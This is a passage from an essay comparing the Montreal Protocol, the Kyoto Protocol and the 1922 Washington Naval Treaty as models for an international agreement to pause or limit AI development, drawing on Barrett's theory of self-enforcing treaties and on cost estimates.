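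On these figures, halving CFCs unilaterally would have brought Americans benefits worth 65 times the cost, so Montreal was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. But acting alone would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. The EPA expected unilateral action to reduce the loss by 2050 from 15.7% to 10.4%, but the loss by 2100 only from 50% to 49%. With the treaty, it expected a loss of 1.2% by 2100.

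The EPA's estimate of the benefits is so large partly because it includes deaths avoided up to 2165 and gives future lives a high weight. Sunstein's rough estimate of the worldwide benefits, based on a Canadian study that stops at 2060, is about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA expected for the United States alone. Even if the EPA overstated the benefits sixtyfold, the United States would still have gained more than it spent by acting alone.

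Kyoto required the United States to cut its emissions to 7% below their 1990 level by 2008–2012. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100, because it required only small cuts and exempted developing countries. The cost to the United States ranged from $91 billion, if countries could pay others anywhere in the world to cut emissions for them, to $852 billion, if they could not. Even the lower figure exceeded the expected benefits of $12 billion. Better verification would not have made the treaty worthwhile for the United States, which expected to lose even if every country complied.

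### What the Senate voted for

In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution urging the president not to sign any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also setting new limits for developing countries over the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. *Political Economy of the Kyoto Protocol* (Barrett 1998) quotes Senator Robert Byrd, who co-wrote the resolution, explaining that serious harm meant "capital flight and a loss of jobs". The resolution was not binding, but ratification would have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

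The senators cannot have relied on the Kyoto figures in Table 16, which appeared three years after the Senate acted. The Clinton administration's estimates also came too late, in 1998. They put the cost at $7 billion to $12 billion a year if countries made the cuts wherever they were cheapest, and perhaps ten times as much otherwise. President Clinton signed the protocol that year but never sent it to the Senate. George W. Bush rejected it in 2001, citing harm to the economy and the exemption of 80% of the world. The published estimates could have informed Bush's decision, but Sunstein accepts that the Senate had acted on a rougher sense that the treaty would cost a lot and achieve little.

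The demand for equal treatment also reflected fear of competition, because energy-intensive factories could move to exempt countries. One study that Barrett cites estimated that for every 100 tons of carbon cut in rich countries, emissions elsewhere would rise by 5 to 10 tons. That loss is small for a whole economy, but it falls heavily on a few industries, which can lobby against a treaty. The Senate had accepted unequal terms in the Montreal Protocol, which it approved unanimously in 1988. The protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, so it would have failed the first condition of the 1997 resolution.

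European governments also took positions that matched their costs. Britain, whose Imperial Chemical Industries exported CFCs, resisted strong controls for years. Richard Benedick (2005), formerly the chief American negotiator on ozone, told a Senate committee that his team had found an official European instruction typed on the letterhead of Atochem, a French chemical company. At Kyoto the Europeans wanted deeper emissions cuts than the Americans did, but cuts had become cheap for Europe. Germany's emissions had already fallen 10% since 1990 because East German industry had collapsed, and Britain's had fallen 5%.

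### Barrett's theory of self-enforcing treaties

A country may gain from a treaty but gain even more by letting others carry it out, so the costs and benefits to one country do not determine whether the treaty will last. No outside authority can stop a country from doing this, a problem that Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treats as the defining feature of such agreements. A treaty lasts only if each member does better by staying in than by leaving, given how the others would actually respond.

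An example based on the formulas in *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) shows how demanding this is. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each country's cut brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. A country that cuts alone loses 1.5, but if all ten cut, each gains 7.5.

A country that leaves this treaty gets 9, because it still benefits from the other nine countries' cuts. Those nine could threaten to stop cutting in response, but the threat isn't credible, because each gets 6.5 by continuing and nothing by stopping. More countries leave for the same reason until three remain, each gaining 0.5. If one of these left, the other two would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so they would stop and the country that left would get nothing. All three therefore stay, and the treaty produces a total gain of 22.5 out of a possible 75.

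If cutting cost 9.5 instead, the countries would gain only if all ten took part. Any departure would end the treaty, so nobody would leave, but the total gain would be just 5. This illustrates Barrett's most pessimistic result, that full cooperation among many countries lasts only if it achieves little.

Barrett also argues that keeping countries in a treaty is harder than making members comply. The worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left, so a threat that deters leaving also deters cheating. This holds only if other members can detect the cheating, which is much less certain for AI.

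### How Montreal made joining worthwhile

The Montreal Protocol penalizes countries for staying out by banning its members from trading CFCs, or products containing them, with non-members. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, explains that such a ban makes joining resemble a coordination game, in which each country wants to join if enough others do.

Table 17 adds a trade ban to the ten-country example. It assumes that a country loses 0.4 for every country it can no longer trade with, and that existing members stay in.

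Table 17. What one country gets by joining or staying out

| Other members | Stays out, no ban | Joins, no ban | Stays out, with ban | Joins, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.8 | −0.9 |
| 6 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 7.5 |

A state is always better off staying out if there is no ban. With the ban, it is better off joining once seven others have joined, and a treaty that includes every state is stable. But the ban leaves early members worse off, so a treaty like this has to start with a large group. Montreal took effect only after at least 11 states, with two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it.

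A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so countries outside a treaty might doubt the threat of one. Barrett (2009) argues in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* that they believed the threat in the Montreal Protocol because members wanted to stop CFC production from moving abroad. When Russia announced that it would miss a 1996 deadline, the other members threatened sanctions and offered money, and Russia drew up a plan to comply.

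From 1990, rich members of the Montreal Protocol paid poorer countries' extra costs of switching from CFCs to other chemicals, a total of more than $2.5 billion by 2009. These payments removed the cost of joining for developing countries, which would have faced the protocol's ban on trade with non-members if they had refused. Their participation was essential, since *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements* estimates that CFC production would have tripled over fifty years without the protocol.

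Kyoto had no comparable penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could demand an easier target for that period or refuse to take part. By 2006 Canada's emissions were 28% above its target, and in 2011 it announced that it was leaving. The 2015 Paris Agreement lets each country set its own target, but the United States still left. Its latest withdrawal took effect in January 2026, according to *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*.

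### The Washington Naval Treaty

The Montreal and Kyoto protocols tried to prevent future harm, while the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 stopped an arms race that was already expensive. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy scrapped warships, largely stopped building battleships for ten years and fixed the relative size of their fleets. The treaty allowed Britain and the United States equal battleship tonnage, and Japan three-fifths as much as each.

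The AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that good arguments against the naval race achieved nothing until Britain could no longer afford it and the United States had little need for more naval power. He expects governments to limit AI in the same way, in reaction to a crisis or to a race that has begun to hurt the leading countries. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short, narrow agreements that leaders could adopt at an emergency summit.

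Leicht's explanation is plausible for Britain, which had large war debts, but it simplifies the American side. The United States had begun a huge shipbuilding programme in 1916, and by 1921 Congress was reluctant to keep paying for it, so it is hard to tell whether the country didn't need the ships or was unwilling to fund them. He also leaves out Japan, which was spending roughly a third of its national budget on its navy.

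The American decision at Washington is the most relevant one for AI. The United States was the country best able to win the naval race, yet it accepted equality with Britain, whereas Trump has refused to slow down on AI because America is ahead. However, battleships earned nothing and taxpayers bore their whole cost, so every government could save money by stopping together. Private investors pay for most frontier AI because they expect a profit, so the AI race may become unaffordable only if those profits fail to appear or accidents become very costly.

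Leicht also argues that governments do not yet agree on how much AI matters. When the Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers for access to American chips, he expected threats and counter-offers from the lower tiers but saw very few. A treaty negotiated before governments agree on AI's importance could collapse once they realise what they have given up. France and Germany similarly turned against binding rules for foundation models.

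Leicht's advice to wait for a crisis works if the first crisis is survivable, as an expensive naval race was, but losing control of AI might not be. Leicht himself warns that leaders under pressure can write bad treaties, and gives Versailles as an example.

### Why AI is a harder case

American companies had made progress on safe substitutes for CFCs by 1986. DuPont, the largest producer, then backed international limits, under which it could expect to sell the replacements. Dugoua (2023) disputes the common story that substitutes were readily available and argues that the protocol itself encouraged innovation. An earlier version, Dugoua (2021), found that after the agreement, patents on CFC substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% compared with similar chemicals unrelated to ozone. A treaty can therefore lower the cost of complying with it.

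An AI treaty might likewise encourage safety research, but nobody knows whether a safe system could do everything a dangerous one can, whereas a refrigerator cools just as well with a different chemical. Much of the income expected from AI depends on its ability to do research unaided, and that ability also makes it dangerous. In this respect AI is more like fossil fuels than refrigerants. Magraw (2008) criticises Sunstein for underestimating how many more activities contribute to climate change than to ozone loss, and general-purpose AI could affect at least as many activities as contribute to climate change.

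The harm from AI is also more disputed than the harm from ozone loss was. Scientists had measured a 40% fall in ozone over Antarctica between 1957 and 1984, and both the EPA and the Council of Economic Advisers expected millions of deaths from skin cancer. Governments still signed with some doubt remaining, as an expert panel did not confirm CFCs as the main cause of the ozone hole until 1988. They could act early because the expected cost was only $21 billion. By the estimates discussed earlier, a one-year AI pause could cost the United States between $170 billion and $11 trillion, and its president does not accept that the danger is real.

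Compliance was easier to observe in the older cases. The Washington treaty had no inspectors, but a battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch. Large data centres are also visible, but improvements in algorithms are not, which is one reason monitoring a US–China pause would be so expensive. The naval powers also got around their limits by competing in cruisers, whose numbers the treaty did not restrict. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the limits ended two years later.

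Barrett's theory gives more reason for optimism about AI in one respect. A first agreement would need only the United States and China, and neither could leave and count on the other to keep to it alone. In most of the race models, each country's threat to resume racing if the other leaves is therefore more credible than a threat by nine countries to resume polluting.

A trade ban like Montreal's would be harder to copy in an AI treaty. Members could refuse to sell advanced chips to countries outside the treaty, a serious threat to most of them. But the United States already restricts those sales to China, so China would lose little more by staying out. If the United States stayed out, other countries would have to cut themselves off from American chips and models to punish it, and few would believe they would. The United States could instead offer to lift its chip restrictions if China joined,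 but it would then lose its main means of staying ahead.
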